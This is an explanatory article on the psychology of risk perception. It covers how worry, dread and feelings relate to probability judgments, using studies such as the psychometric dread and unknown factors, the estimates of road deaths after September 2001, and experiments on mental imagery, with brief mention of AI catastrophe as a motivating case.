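# Worry about Catastrophic Risk and What It Says about Probability

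## Worry, risk and degree of belief

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and feel about them. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked why people fear some hazards far more than others, and whether fear grows with the danger. Most of their work concerns familiar hazards such as flying, floods and illness. It is also relevant to catastrophes that have never happened, including the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or comparably severe harm. This is because people often cite their own worry as a reason to take such a danger seriously, or other people's calm as a reason to dismiss it.

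How well a person's worry indicates her belief about a risk is a separate question from how well it indicates the risk itself. Suppose a woman who lives below an old dam says, "I am very worried about this." She may worry a great deal while thinking a failure very improbable, in which case her remark is a poor guide to her belief. Or her worry may match her belief exactly, but the belief is wrong because she has never seen an inspection report. Her worry may even be a better guide to the dam's condition than her stated belief is, if damp patches on the wall have unsettled her without her working out why.

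### The basic terms

Affect is the broadest term for feeling. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person may experience as a feeling or attach to a thing. They describe affective responses as rapid and automatic, and a single word such as "treasure" can trigger one.

*Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* repeats a definition of worry by the psychologist Borkovec and colleagues as "a chain of thoughts and images, negatively affect-laden and relatively uncontrollable". They also describe worry as an attempt to solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain and might be bad.

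Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, links worry to uncertainty about what will happen and whether one can cope, and hopelessness to a bad outcome that seems certain and beyond anyone's influence. On this account, a woman who became sure that a dam would fail might stop worrying and despair instead, so a low level of worry need not mean that a person thinks the harm unlikely. In two German surveys about climate change, of 339 and 313 people, Saalwirth found that only worry was associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour and only hopelessness with lower well-being, so the two feelings do seem to be distinct. Saalwirth did not ask respondents for probabilities, though, so the link between hopelessness and certainty rests here on theory.

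Fear is more immediate than worry. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025) treat fear as arousal in response to a threat and anxiety as what people feel while approaching or anticipating one. They note that the two become harder to distinguish as the threat gets closer.

Dread is the displeasure of looking ahead to something bad. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, contrast it with savouring, the pleasure of looking ahead to something good. Dread does not require uncertainty. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, observe that people who know pain is coming sometimes prefer to have it sooner, which makes sense if waiting is itself unpleasant. According to *Social discounting of pain*, some researchers use "dread" to mean a felt or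 bodily state, while others use it to mean how much worse waiting makes an option. Psychologists who ask people to rate many hazards also use the word for a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, not a feeling, and it is expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in a dam failure this winter is 2 per cent thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of fifty.

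With coin tosses or car journeys, "how likely" can mean how often something happens over many repetitions. But this dam will face this winter only once. For a one-off event, "how likely" means the probability that the available evidence supports, which here includes the dam's age, its inspection record, the rainfall forecast and the failure rate of similar dams. Even if the evidence supports only a rough range, some credences will be too high and others too low. The probability also changes with the evidence. If an inspector finds a crack that has been there for years, the probability of failure goes up that day, although the dam is no weaker than it was the day before.

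### The risk-as-feelings hypothesis

Most theories of risky choice descend from expected utility theory, in which a person values each possible outcome, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. In these theories, feelings at the moment of choice are by-products that don't affect the choice. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued instead that people both think about a risk and react to it emotionally, that each response influences the other, and that behaviour results from both.

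Thought-out assessments of a risk and emotional reactions to it have partly different causes. An assessment depends mainly on how probable the outcomes are and how bad they would be. Emotional reactions depend on those things too, but also on how vividly a person can picture the harm, whether the person has lived through something like it, and how soon it is expected. Probability also affects feelings differently from how it affects assessments. In experiments with electric shocks, for instance, the stated chance of a shock made little difference to bodily arousal unless it was zero. A person's feelings about a risk can therefore differ from their assessment of it, and Loewenstein and colleagues hold that the feelings often govern behaviour when that happens.

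People can fear an event even when they judge its odds correctly. Many people are afraid of plane crashes, which they recognise as highly unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more probable. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* gives the example of people who accept that their chance of a brain tumour is extremely low but are frightened of one anyway.

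Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment on how people react as a risk gets closer in time. One of them, Welch, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week, then let everyone reconsider when the moment came. Six of the nine volunteers backed out, and none of the 49 students who had declined changed their minds. Welch then repeated the procedure, showing some students two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before they first decided. Of those students, 6 per cent volunteered, against 33 per cent of the others, and they rated their fear of telling the joke at 7.3 on a ten-point scale, against 6.1. The film had no bearing on how the joke would be received. However, the groups were small, and there is no record of how likely the students thought embarrassment was, so their estimates may have changed as well as their feelings.

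The hypothesis allows that feelings can also be useful. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game in which two of four decks paid well but lost money in the long run. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, yet they returned to the losing decks sooner after a penalty than other players did. Unlike the other players, they showed no stress response in their skin just before a risky draw. One reading is that the patients knew the decks were risky but lacked the fear that would have led them to act on that knowledge. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the injury may have impaired the patients in other ways too, and that the patients would have done better than the other players in a game where the frightening decks paid best over time.

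All this concerns the relation between feeling and belief. Whether the belief, or the feeling, fits the actual danger is a separate matter.

### Feelings now and feelings expected later

Loewenstein and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emotion that ordinary talk about worry can confuse. *Anticipatory* emotions are feelings a person has now about what might happen, while *anticipated* emotions are feelings the person expects to have once the outcome is known. The woman below the dam may lie awake worrying tonight, and she may also expect to bitterly regret staying if the dam breaks. Expected regret fits easily into the older theories as one more consequence to weigh by its probability, but the worry that keeps her awake does not.

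The difference shows in how researchers word their questions. Rustam, Sianipar and Takwin (2026), in *An Investigation on Integral Emotions as Parallel Predictors for Risky Financial Behavior*, asked 640 Indonesians how they felt "right now" about taking on a loan, and separately how they thought they would feel when they got the results. Not all researchers use "anticipatory" the same way. Dawson and Johnson reserve it for feelings during the wait after a choice, which can affect the choice only if the chooser foresees them.

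Researchers disagree about whether current or expected feelings have more influence on choices. *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* (Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Schlösser and colleagues in which students chose between a sure $5 and a coin toss for $10. The students' current feelings predicted their choices even after the researchers controlled for expected feelings and the students' subjective probabilities. The paper also cites research on the turn of the millennium in which expected feelings had a stronger effect on the precautions people took. Expected feelings are less useful than current ones for inferring what someone believes. "I would never forgive myself if it broke" describes how bad the failure would be, and a person can say it sincerely whether they think the chance of failure is 50 per cent or one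 in a million.

### What researchers measure

Research on worry and risk uses several measures, and each can change for reasons unrelated to how likely a participant thinks the harm is.

| Measure | What participants do | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported worry | Rate how worried they are | How bad, vivid or near the harm is |
| Bodily arousal | Wear sensors for heart rate, breathing or skin response | Exertion, excitement, medication |
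| Rating of risk | Rate how "risky" something is | What each person takes "risky" to mean |
| Willingness to pay | Name the most they would pay to avoid the harm | Wealth, and how bad the harm is |
| Stated probability | Give a number, or mark a scale from unlikely to likely | Unease with numbers, the wording of the scale |

The mismatch is largest between what people report and what their bodies do. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, put the most optimistic estimates of the variance that reported fear shares with other measures at about 27 to 28 per cent, equivalent to a correlation of a little over 0.5. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, can calm the body without necessarily making the person feel less afraid. Daugherty and colleagues had students walk along a virtual plank some eighty storeys up, with a real plank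 underfoot. Reported fear and heart rate both rose, but the students who reported the largest increase in fear were not reliably those whose hearts sped up most. At most 36 of the 57 students supplied bodily data, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. A brain-imaging study, *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, found that reported fear and bodily responses did generally go together, although different patterns of brain activity predicted each.

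Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some neuroscientists regard fear as the output of a single brain circuit and verbal reports as a noisy measure of it. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues hold instead that the conscious experience is the fear, and that a racing heart is a defensive response that often accompanies it. The dispute can stay open here, because on either view a finding about heart rates is not yet a finding about worry.

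People can also worry more about an outcome without thinking it more likely. *Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry, Perceived Threat* reports an experiment in which researchers directed some participants towards negative thoughts about a topic that worried them, and others towards positive ones. The negative groups rated the feared outcome as worse (an average of 8.26 against 7.00), but their ratings of its likelihood hardly differed from the others' (6.35 against 6.05). A person who sounds more worried than last week may simply have been thinking about how bad the outcome would be.

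The results differ again for financial risks. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, in a study by Weber and Hsee, the prices people put on risky investments varied with the probabilities of gain and loss much more than the worry they expected to feel about holding them. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because finding a statistically significant effect on prices but not on worry does not establish that the two effects differ.

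"Risk perception" is the term that needs the most caution, because it can refer to almost any of these measures. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, reviewed survey research and found that many measures under that name were either generic or confined to judgments of probability. Rustam and colleagues, by contrast, used a scale that combined likelihood, severity and worry. If a population's "perceived risk" of some technology rises on such a scale, people may have come to think harm is more likely or more severe, or they may just be more worried.

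### Worry as evidence

A feeling with many causes can still be evidence of one of them. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm sounds on 90 per cent of evenings when there is a fire and, because of toast, on 30 per cent of evenings when there is none. Its likelihood ratio for fire is 90 divided by 30, which is 3. A second alarm, in the hall away from the toaster, also sounds on 90 per cent of evenings with a fire but on only 1 per cent of evenings without one, so its ratio is 90. The two alarms detect fires equally well, but the hall alarm's sounding is much stronger evidence of a fire because it rarely sounds for any other reason.

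Multiplying the ratio by the odds of fire before the alarm went off gives the odds afterwards. If a fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. If the kitchen alarm sounds, they rise to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3 per cent. If the hall alarm sounds instead, they rise to 90 to 999, or about 8 per cent. Silence also changes the odds. The kitchen alarm stays quiet on 10 per cent of evenings with a fire and 70 per cent of evenings without, so its silence cuts the odds of fire to a seventh of what they were. An alarm with a dead battery is silent whether or not there is a fire, so its ratio is 1 and its silence gives no reassurance.

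The worry of the woman below the dam is evidence about both her belief and the dam, with a separate likelihood ratio for each. For her belief, the ratio is how much more probable such worry would be if she thought a failure likely than if she thought it unlikely. For the dam, it is how much more probable the worry would be if the dam were unsound than if it were sound. A television drama about a burst dam can make her worry whatever she believes and whatever state the dam is in, so it pulls both ratios towards 1. If a spreading crack prompted her worry, the worry is better evidence about the dam, since sound dams seldom have spreading cracks.

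The ratio for belief also depends on who is worrying, because some people's feelings follow probabilities more closely than others' do. *What if I am the one?* presents a method for measuring how closely they do so, in which participants rate their worry or excitement about 14 risky events, each with a stated probability. "I am very worried" is good evidence of a high credence from someone whose worry rises and falls with the odds, but weak evidence from someone who is alarmed by any chance at all. Either person may be worried without having examined the evidence about the risk.

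## Dread and lack of control

Some hazards alarm most people far more than their death tolls would suggest. Nuclear power is the standard example. To find out why, researchers mainly use the psychometric paradigm, in which they ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities and then look for the dimensions behind the ratings.

The method began as a response to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer from economic and accident data how much risk society accepts. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, the public tolerates roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led them and others to ask people directly how much risk they accept.

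### From ratings to a map

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published the founding study, *How safe is safe enough?*, in 1978. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, bicycles and nuclear power. Those who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk of dying.

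Participants also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. They also judged whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

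The analysis starts with a table of mean scores, with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine qualities. Many of the columns are correlated. For instance, hazards that people call voluntary also tend to be ones they call controllable and well known. Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that can reproduce most of these correlations. Each quality has a loading on each factor, which works much like a correlation and runs from -1 to 1. Each hazard has a score on each factor, so researchers can plot it as a point on a map. Researchers name the factors based on their own interpretation.

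Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and again found that two factors were enough. The loadings from both studies are below. Each row is labeled with the high end of its scale, so a negative loading for "controllable" means that *un*controllable hazards score high on that factor.

| Quality | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 data | Dread factor, 2013 data |
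|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | -0.45 | 0.83 | -0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | -0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | -0.28 | 0.85 | -0.10 |
| Controllable | -0.83 | -0.24 | -0.34 | -0.88 |
| Old | -0.87 | 0.14 | -0.88 | -0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | -0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | -0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | -0.70 | 0.67 |

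The 1978 dread factor, originally called "severity", mostly reflected whether a mishap kills. Dread itself loaded slightly more on the other factor, and lack of control did so much more clearly. The version now in textbooks comes from later work, especially Paul Slovic's 1987 review in *Science*. In that version, the dread factor includes lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers hazards that are unobservable, new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

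Nuclear power was at or near the bad extreme on almost every quality. In the rankings Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths per year, but laypeople called a hazard riskier, and wanted government to regulate it more strictly, the higher it scored on the dread factor.

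Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople give estimates of annual deaths somewhat like the technical ones, but that their ratings of "risk" differ from their own estimates. Ignorance of the death toll therefore does not explain the gap between lay risk ratings and technical estimates. Lay participants in this research expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list, but many also expected enormous losses in a disastrous year. Their high ratings of its risk may have reflected this belief about rare catastrophes as well as a feeling.

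Two features of the questions limit what the map can show about worry. Participants did not rate the probability of a mishap on any of the nine scales, so the 1978 analysis did not compare dread with probability. On the dread scale, they rated whether "people" can think calmly about a hazard or feel a gut-level dread of it, so a participant who felt nothing about nuclear power could still give it a 7.

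### How well the map has held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the 75 who had read the instructions, 33 of whom judged risk. The order of the hazards had barely changed in 35 years, with correlations between the old and new rankings of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Nuclear power was still dreaded, but it had fallen to tenth of 30 hazards on the unknown factor. Dread and the unknown factor together predicted 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk between hazards.

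Control moved from one factor to the other, as the table shows. The move may be partly noise, because both samples were too small for a formal comparison of the loadings, but it brings the results closer to Slovic's later versions of the map.

A larger replication, planned in public before any data came in, tested the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit but did not test the dread factor. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, accepted its protocol in June 2022. Frank (2022) reports the results in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, a thesis with the same title as the protocol. Across 18 items, higher ratings of benefit went with lower ratings of risk. The correlation was -0.63 when different people gave the two ratings and -0.69 when the same people gave both. Frank presents this as agreeing with the 1978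 study, *How safe is safe enough?*, but that study's abstract reports "little systematic relationship" between existing risks and benefits, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none either.

The best recent replication of the dread and unknown factors is *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025). In the study, 382 people rated 24 items, nine of them new concerns such as global warming and fake news. Both factors appeared again in the averaged ratings, but support for them in individual people's ratings was only modest.

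The map looks less tidy when it covers many more hazards. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each source was, from -100 to 100, and another of 2,360 people rated the sources on the nine classic qualities. The quality ratings varied mainly along a single dimension, centred on dread and fatality, which correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also didn't match the old unknown factor, because "new" and "unknown" belonged at least as much to the first dimension. The earlier map, built on 30 items from the 1970s, may look neat partly because of which items were chosen.

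"Artificial intelligence" is one of the 1,004 entries. The raters finished on 10 October 2022, just before the public launch of ChatGPT, and saw only the name of the technology. Its ratings therefore reflect how people regarded AI in general before most of them had used a chatbot, and are weak evidence of how they regard an AI catastrophe.

Other studies have found that lack of control does not always group with dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analysed American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

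*An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* (Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman, 2024) found a similar split for everyday products. In its first study, 973 people rated products such as fridges and magnetic toys on 11 qualities. Control, blame and responsibility formed one factor. Worry, severity of injury, likelihood of injury and how well people at risk know the danger formed another. Products that worried people more tended to be ones they thought more likely to hurt someone. This is a correlation across product averages, and severity also correlated with both, but it is evidence against treating dread and judged likelihood as unrelated.

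The map also depends on the kind of question people are asked. Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, instead of having them rate each hazard on a list of qualities. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales are very different. Slovic and colleagues concluded from such results that there is "no universal cognitive map".

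### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than it seems to. In his analyses of individual people's ratings, the usual factors accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in perceived risk. He also argued that the standard list of qualities leaves out important ones, such as whether a technology seems to interfere with nature.

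Averaging can produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose ratings of risk vary for two reasons. Hazards differ in ways everyone agrees on, with a variance of 1, and each person departs from the consensus in their own way, with a variance of 3. Suppose also that dread accounts for 80 per cent of the agreed variance and none of the personal variance. Among individual ratings, dread then explains 0.8 of the total variance of 4, or 20 per cent. Averaging the same ratings over 75 people shrinks the personal variance from 3 to 0.04, so dread explains 0.8 of 1.04, or 77 per cent.

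Slovic and colleagues, who founded the method, listed as an open question whether maps built from group averages describe how individuals see particular hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averages probably make people look more consistent than they are. The high percentages help explain why the public as a whole finds nuclear power more alarming than X-rays, but they are a poor explanation of why one neighbour worries about a reactor and another does not. The dread factor probably accounts for only a modest part of a particular person's worry.

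### What control does on its own

Ratings of hazards offer little support for the view, common among writers on risk, that lack of control increases perceived risk. *Evaluating Determinants of Environmental Risk Perception for Risk Management in Contaminated Sites*, for example, says that risks seem greater to people who feel unable to control them, and gives nuclear plants and air travel as examples. In the 1978 data, however, the correlation between controllability and perceived risk was only -0.04, while the correlation for dread was 0.64.

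In the 2013 data, hazards that seemed more controllable also seemed riskier when the other eight qualities were held constant. Each one-point step towards "controllable" went with a 14.7-point increase in perceived risk, on a scale where the average item scored about 35. Handguns, smoking and motorcycles help to explain this, since participants thought them dangerous but fairly controllable. Thirty hazards are too few to separate nine overlapping qualities precisely, so the figure deserves little trust. But the two studies together give no reason to think that lack of control alone makes a hazard seem riskier.

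These participants were judging the danger to society, but control may matter more when people judge their own safety. In 1981, Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students how safely they drove compared with the rest of their group, and 88 per cent of the Americans and 77 per cent of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half. Frank McKenna found in 1993 that people thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they imagined driving, but not when they imagined being a passenger. People seem to feel safer because they believe they are in control, and not just because they are generally optimistic.

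The reassurance is partly justified, because a driver can stay sober, slow down in rain and stop when tired, while an airline passenger can do nothing comparable. But no more than half of a group can be in its safer half, so many of Svenson's students were wrong about how much their own driving protected them. Even a careful driver can do little about a lorry that crosses the central line. Feeling in control is evidence of lower risk to the extent that a person's actions affect the outcome, and people seem to overestimate how much theirs do.

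Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated commercial aviation at 4.49 for dread and motor vehicles at 2.56. They thought aviation was much less controllable, at 2.68 against 4.41. But those who judged risk gave aviation a score of 34 and motor vehicles 50, so participants as a group dreaded aviation more even though they correctly judged it to be safer.

### Driving after 11 September 2001

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead and died on the road as a result. He attributed the switch to fear of "dread risks", a term that he and others use more narrowly than the psychometric researchers do. Bodemer and colleagues (2013) use it for rare events that kill many people at once, such as some earthquakes and terrorist attacks. For example, a risk that 100 people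 will die together is a dread risk, while a risk that ten people will die each year for ten years is a continuous risk.

Air travel fell after the attacks and road travel rose, most of all on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. To estimate the number of extra road deaths, Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. In a 2004 paper, he estimated about 350 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. In a 2006 paper covering a full year, he estimated about 1,500.

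The estimate of extra road deaths depends heavily on the baseline. Traffic in the United States had been growing for years, so an average of the five previous years may set the expected number of deaths too low. However, economists who controlled for other influences on road deaths did not find a smaller effect. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated in 2009 that the attacks may have led to as many as 2,300 extra road deaths.

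Su and colleagues disputed the cause in 2009, arguing that the extra deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that stress and impaired driving explained them better than extra miles did. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with an analysis in which deaths rose more in states where driving had risen more.

Even if people did switch to the road, dread may not have been the reason. Flying had become slower and more irritating. In separate work, Blalock and colleagues attributed a fall of about 6 per cent in passenger numbers to the new baggage screening alone. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) mentions that some people who refuse to fly after a crash accept that the risk is tiny, but stay on the ground partly because they expect to be anxious on the flight. Traffic statistics record only behaviour, and nobody asked the drivers how worried they were or how likely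 they thought another hijacking was.

It was also reasonable for people to think another attack more likely than before, since four hijackings in one morning were strong evidence that an organised group could carry one out and might do so again. But Sivak and Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on the scale of 11 September would have had to occur about once a month for flying to become as dangerous as driving the same distance on rural interstates. Someone who reasonably thought another attack had become much more likely could therefore still have been safer flying than driving.

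### Outrage and legitimate values

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman uses "outrage" to mean what people feel about a risk that is unfair, imposed on them, or managed by people they distrust. Sandman and colleagues tested its effect in experiments published in 1998. Some participants read about radiation from nuclear waste and others about radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The researchers varied the stated level of risk separately. At the same level of risk, participants who read about the waste saw a greater threat. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk. Explanations that compared the risk with normal levels weakened the effect of outrage, but it was still as large as that of about a 2,000-fold increase.

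The figure of 4,000 reflects how weakly people respond to stated risk as well as how strongly they respond to outrage. If a 4,000-fold increase in risk hardly changes perceived threat, a modest effect of outrage is enough to match it. Participants may also have had a reason to respond differently to the same number. Those who suspected the operators of a waste site of hiding problems may not have believed the operators' estimate, whereas nobody has a motive to lie about radon in a cellar. The experiment therefore shows that the source of a risk strongly affects how threatening it seems, but it does not show that participants simply ignored the probability.

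Some scholars deny that responses like these are mistakes. The legal scholars Clayton Gillette and James Krier argued in 1990 that the public and the experts have competing rationalities, and an appendix to a National Academies volume describes laypeople and experts as "solving different problems". An expert who counts deaths treats ten dead mountaineers and ten dead residents near a chemical plant as equal losses. But the mountaineers chose the danger and enjoyed the climb, while the residents may have had no choice and received none of the profit. A person can think the residents' deaths are worse without misjudging how many people will die.

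Catastrophic potential can also matter in its own right. Slovic and colleagues discuss a proposal from the literature to set the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people at *N* raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, a single accident with 100 deaths has the same social cost as 100 accidents with one death each. If *a* is 1.5, the single accident has a social cost of 1,000 units, while the hundred small ones total only 100. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such simple formula would be adequate. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time and was likely to cause few if any later cancers, yet it changed the whole nuclear industry. They suggested that the public had taken the accident as information about trouble to come, in which case the alarm was a response to evidence and the number of deaths was the wrong way to measure it.

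Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. But he argues that this does not justify focusing on how bad an outcome would be and neglecting how likely it is. In his view, treating a 1 per cent chance of some harm as nearly equivalent to a 99 per cent chance reflects no special value. He thinks experts reason more clearly here because counting expected deaths requires them to consider probability. When nobody can assign a probability, he allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible.

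The two sides are largely answering different questions. Values such as fairness and consent bear on how bad a harm would be and how much society should spend to prevent it, while Sunstein's complaint is about likelihood. Suppose the owner of the old dam upstream profits from it, while the woman who lives below bears the risk without having agreed to it. Her anger is a good reason to demand repairs even at a probability of failure she would accept from her own dam. The unfairness does not make the dam more likely to fail, unless the owner, who will not be flooded, also spends less on inspections.

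## Mental images of harm, and catastrophes that are hard to picture

The dread factor describes which hazards people fear, but not how a hazard comes to frighten a particular person. One common explanation is that a description of the hazard makes the person picture the harm, the image evokes a feeling, and the strength of that feeling determines how much they worry. If so, people should worry more about a danger that is easy to picture than about an equally likely one that is not, and they may hardly worry about a catastrophe that nobody can picture.

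The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross illustrated the effect of description in 1980 with two reports of the same death. In one, Jack "sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident"; in the other, a lorry rolled onto his car and crushed his skull. Only the second describes much that a reader can picture. People also differ in how well they form images. White found in 1978 that people who reported vivid imagery salivated more than others while thinking about their favourite food.

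This account is easy to confuse with the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People who use the heuristic judge how often an event happens by how easily they can think of examples. Suppose the woman who lives below the old dam remembers three dam failures from the news and concludes that dams often fail. Availability has changed her estimate. If she instead pictures water coming through the bedroom window and feels sick, but still thinks that dams almost never fail, the image has changed her worry but not her estimate. A single news photograph could change both, which makes many of the experiments hard to interpret.

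### Insurance against terrorism

In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. On average, those offered cover for death from terrorist acts would pay $14.12, while those offered cover for death for any reason would pay $12.03. The broader policy also covers terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. Others would pay an average of $10.31 for cover against mechanical failure, so the amounts for the two narrow policies add up to about twice the amount for the policy that included both risks.

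One explanation is that "terrorist acts", unlike "any reason", produces a frightening image. But naming a cause can also remind people of a way to die they would otherwise have overlooked. The same researchers found that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering "any reason", although neither phrase is especially frightening. Reminders probably explain part of the terrorism result too. The purchases were hypothetical, and the difference of about $2 is modest.

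A survey that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978 better separates feeling from belief. People who had been through a flood or an earthquake, or knew someone who had, were more likely to buy insurance, even after the researchers controlled for how likely respondents thought another disaster was. Fear may be one reason, but people with such experience, or with insured neighbours, may also know more about what insurance does.

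### "10 of every 100" and "10%"

The same probability can also seem more threatening when it is stated as a count of people. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones. Of those who read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act in the months after discharge, 41 per cent refused, compared with 21 per cent of those who read that such patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so. In follow-up work, "10%" brought to mind fairly harmless images of one person, while "10 of every 100" brought to mind violent patients.

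When clinicians made their own estimates, they judged violence less likely on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. Yet for the same estimated likelihood, they rated a patient as a higher risk if they had used the frequency scale. The frequency scale therefore made violence seem more threatening without making it seem more likely.

*Communicating Violence Risk* gives the usual explanation, that frequencies are easier to visualise than probabilities. If 20 of every 100 patients are violent, some people do get hurt, but a reader told that Mr Jones has a 20 per cent chance of being violent can still imagine him harming no one. Clarity may also matter. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, points out that "the chance is 10%" leaves unclear what group the percentage refers to. It allows either format as long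 as the group is named.

How a risk is presented matters outside psychiatry too. In a preregistered survey of 2,500 people, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* presented five risks of dying from an infection, either as percentages or in one of three frequency formats. Format affected how high people rated the risk at all five levels. For a 5 per cent risk, it accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in ratings. The survey did not measure mental images, so it is better evidence that format affects ratings than that images explain the effect.

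### Asking people to picture the harm

In more direct tests, researchers measure what people imagine or tell them what to imagine. Traczyk, Sobkow and Zaleskiewicz (2015), in *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking*, had 60 students read ten scenarios, such as postponing an urgent hospital examination because of a project at work. The students wrote down their first three thoughts about each scenario and rated how negative those thoughts were. They then rated how stressful and how risky the situation was, from 1 to 10, and how willing they would be to take the risk, from 1 to 5.

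Each step towards more negative thoughts went with 1.02 more points of stress. Each extra point of stress went with 0.44 more points of perceived risk, and each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.18 fewer points of willingness. Multiplying these figures gives a drop in willingness of about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each step towards more negative thoughts. This effect is small, and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain because the researchers did not control what the students thought about. Students may have had darker thoughts because they already considered a situation dangerous.

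Sobkow, Traczyk and Zaleskiewicz (2016), in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, dealt with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In their first experiment, with 105 volunteers, one group imagined and wrote down three bad consequences of each risky act while the other did simple sums. The group that imagined harm reported more negative feeling (5.36 against 4.57 on a ten-point scale) and rated the acts riskier (7.13 against 5.66). But writing down bad consequences also gives people reasons to think an act dangerous, so the difference in risk ratings may not have come from feeling.

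In their second experiment, 124 volunteers imagined either bad or good consequences, and the two groups rated their images as about equally intense. Those who imagined bad consequences felt much worse and were less willing to take the risks. Sobkow and colleagues combined willingness and riskiness into a single score and concluded that negative feeling raises perceived risk. But when asked directly how risky the acts were, the two groups gave almost the same average rating (7.11 after bad images and 7.19 after good ones), which is evidence against that conclusion. The images seem to have changed how people felt and how willing they were to take the risks, but not how risky they thought the acts were.

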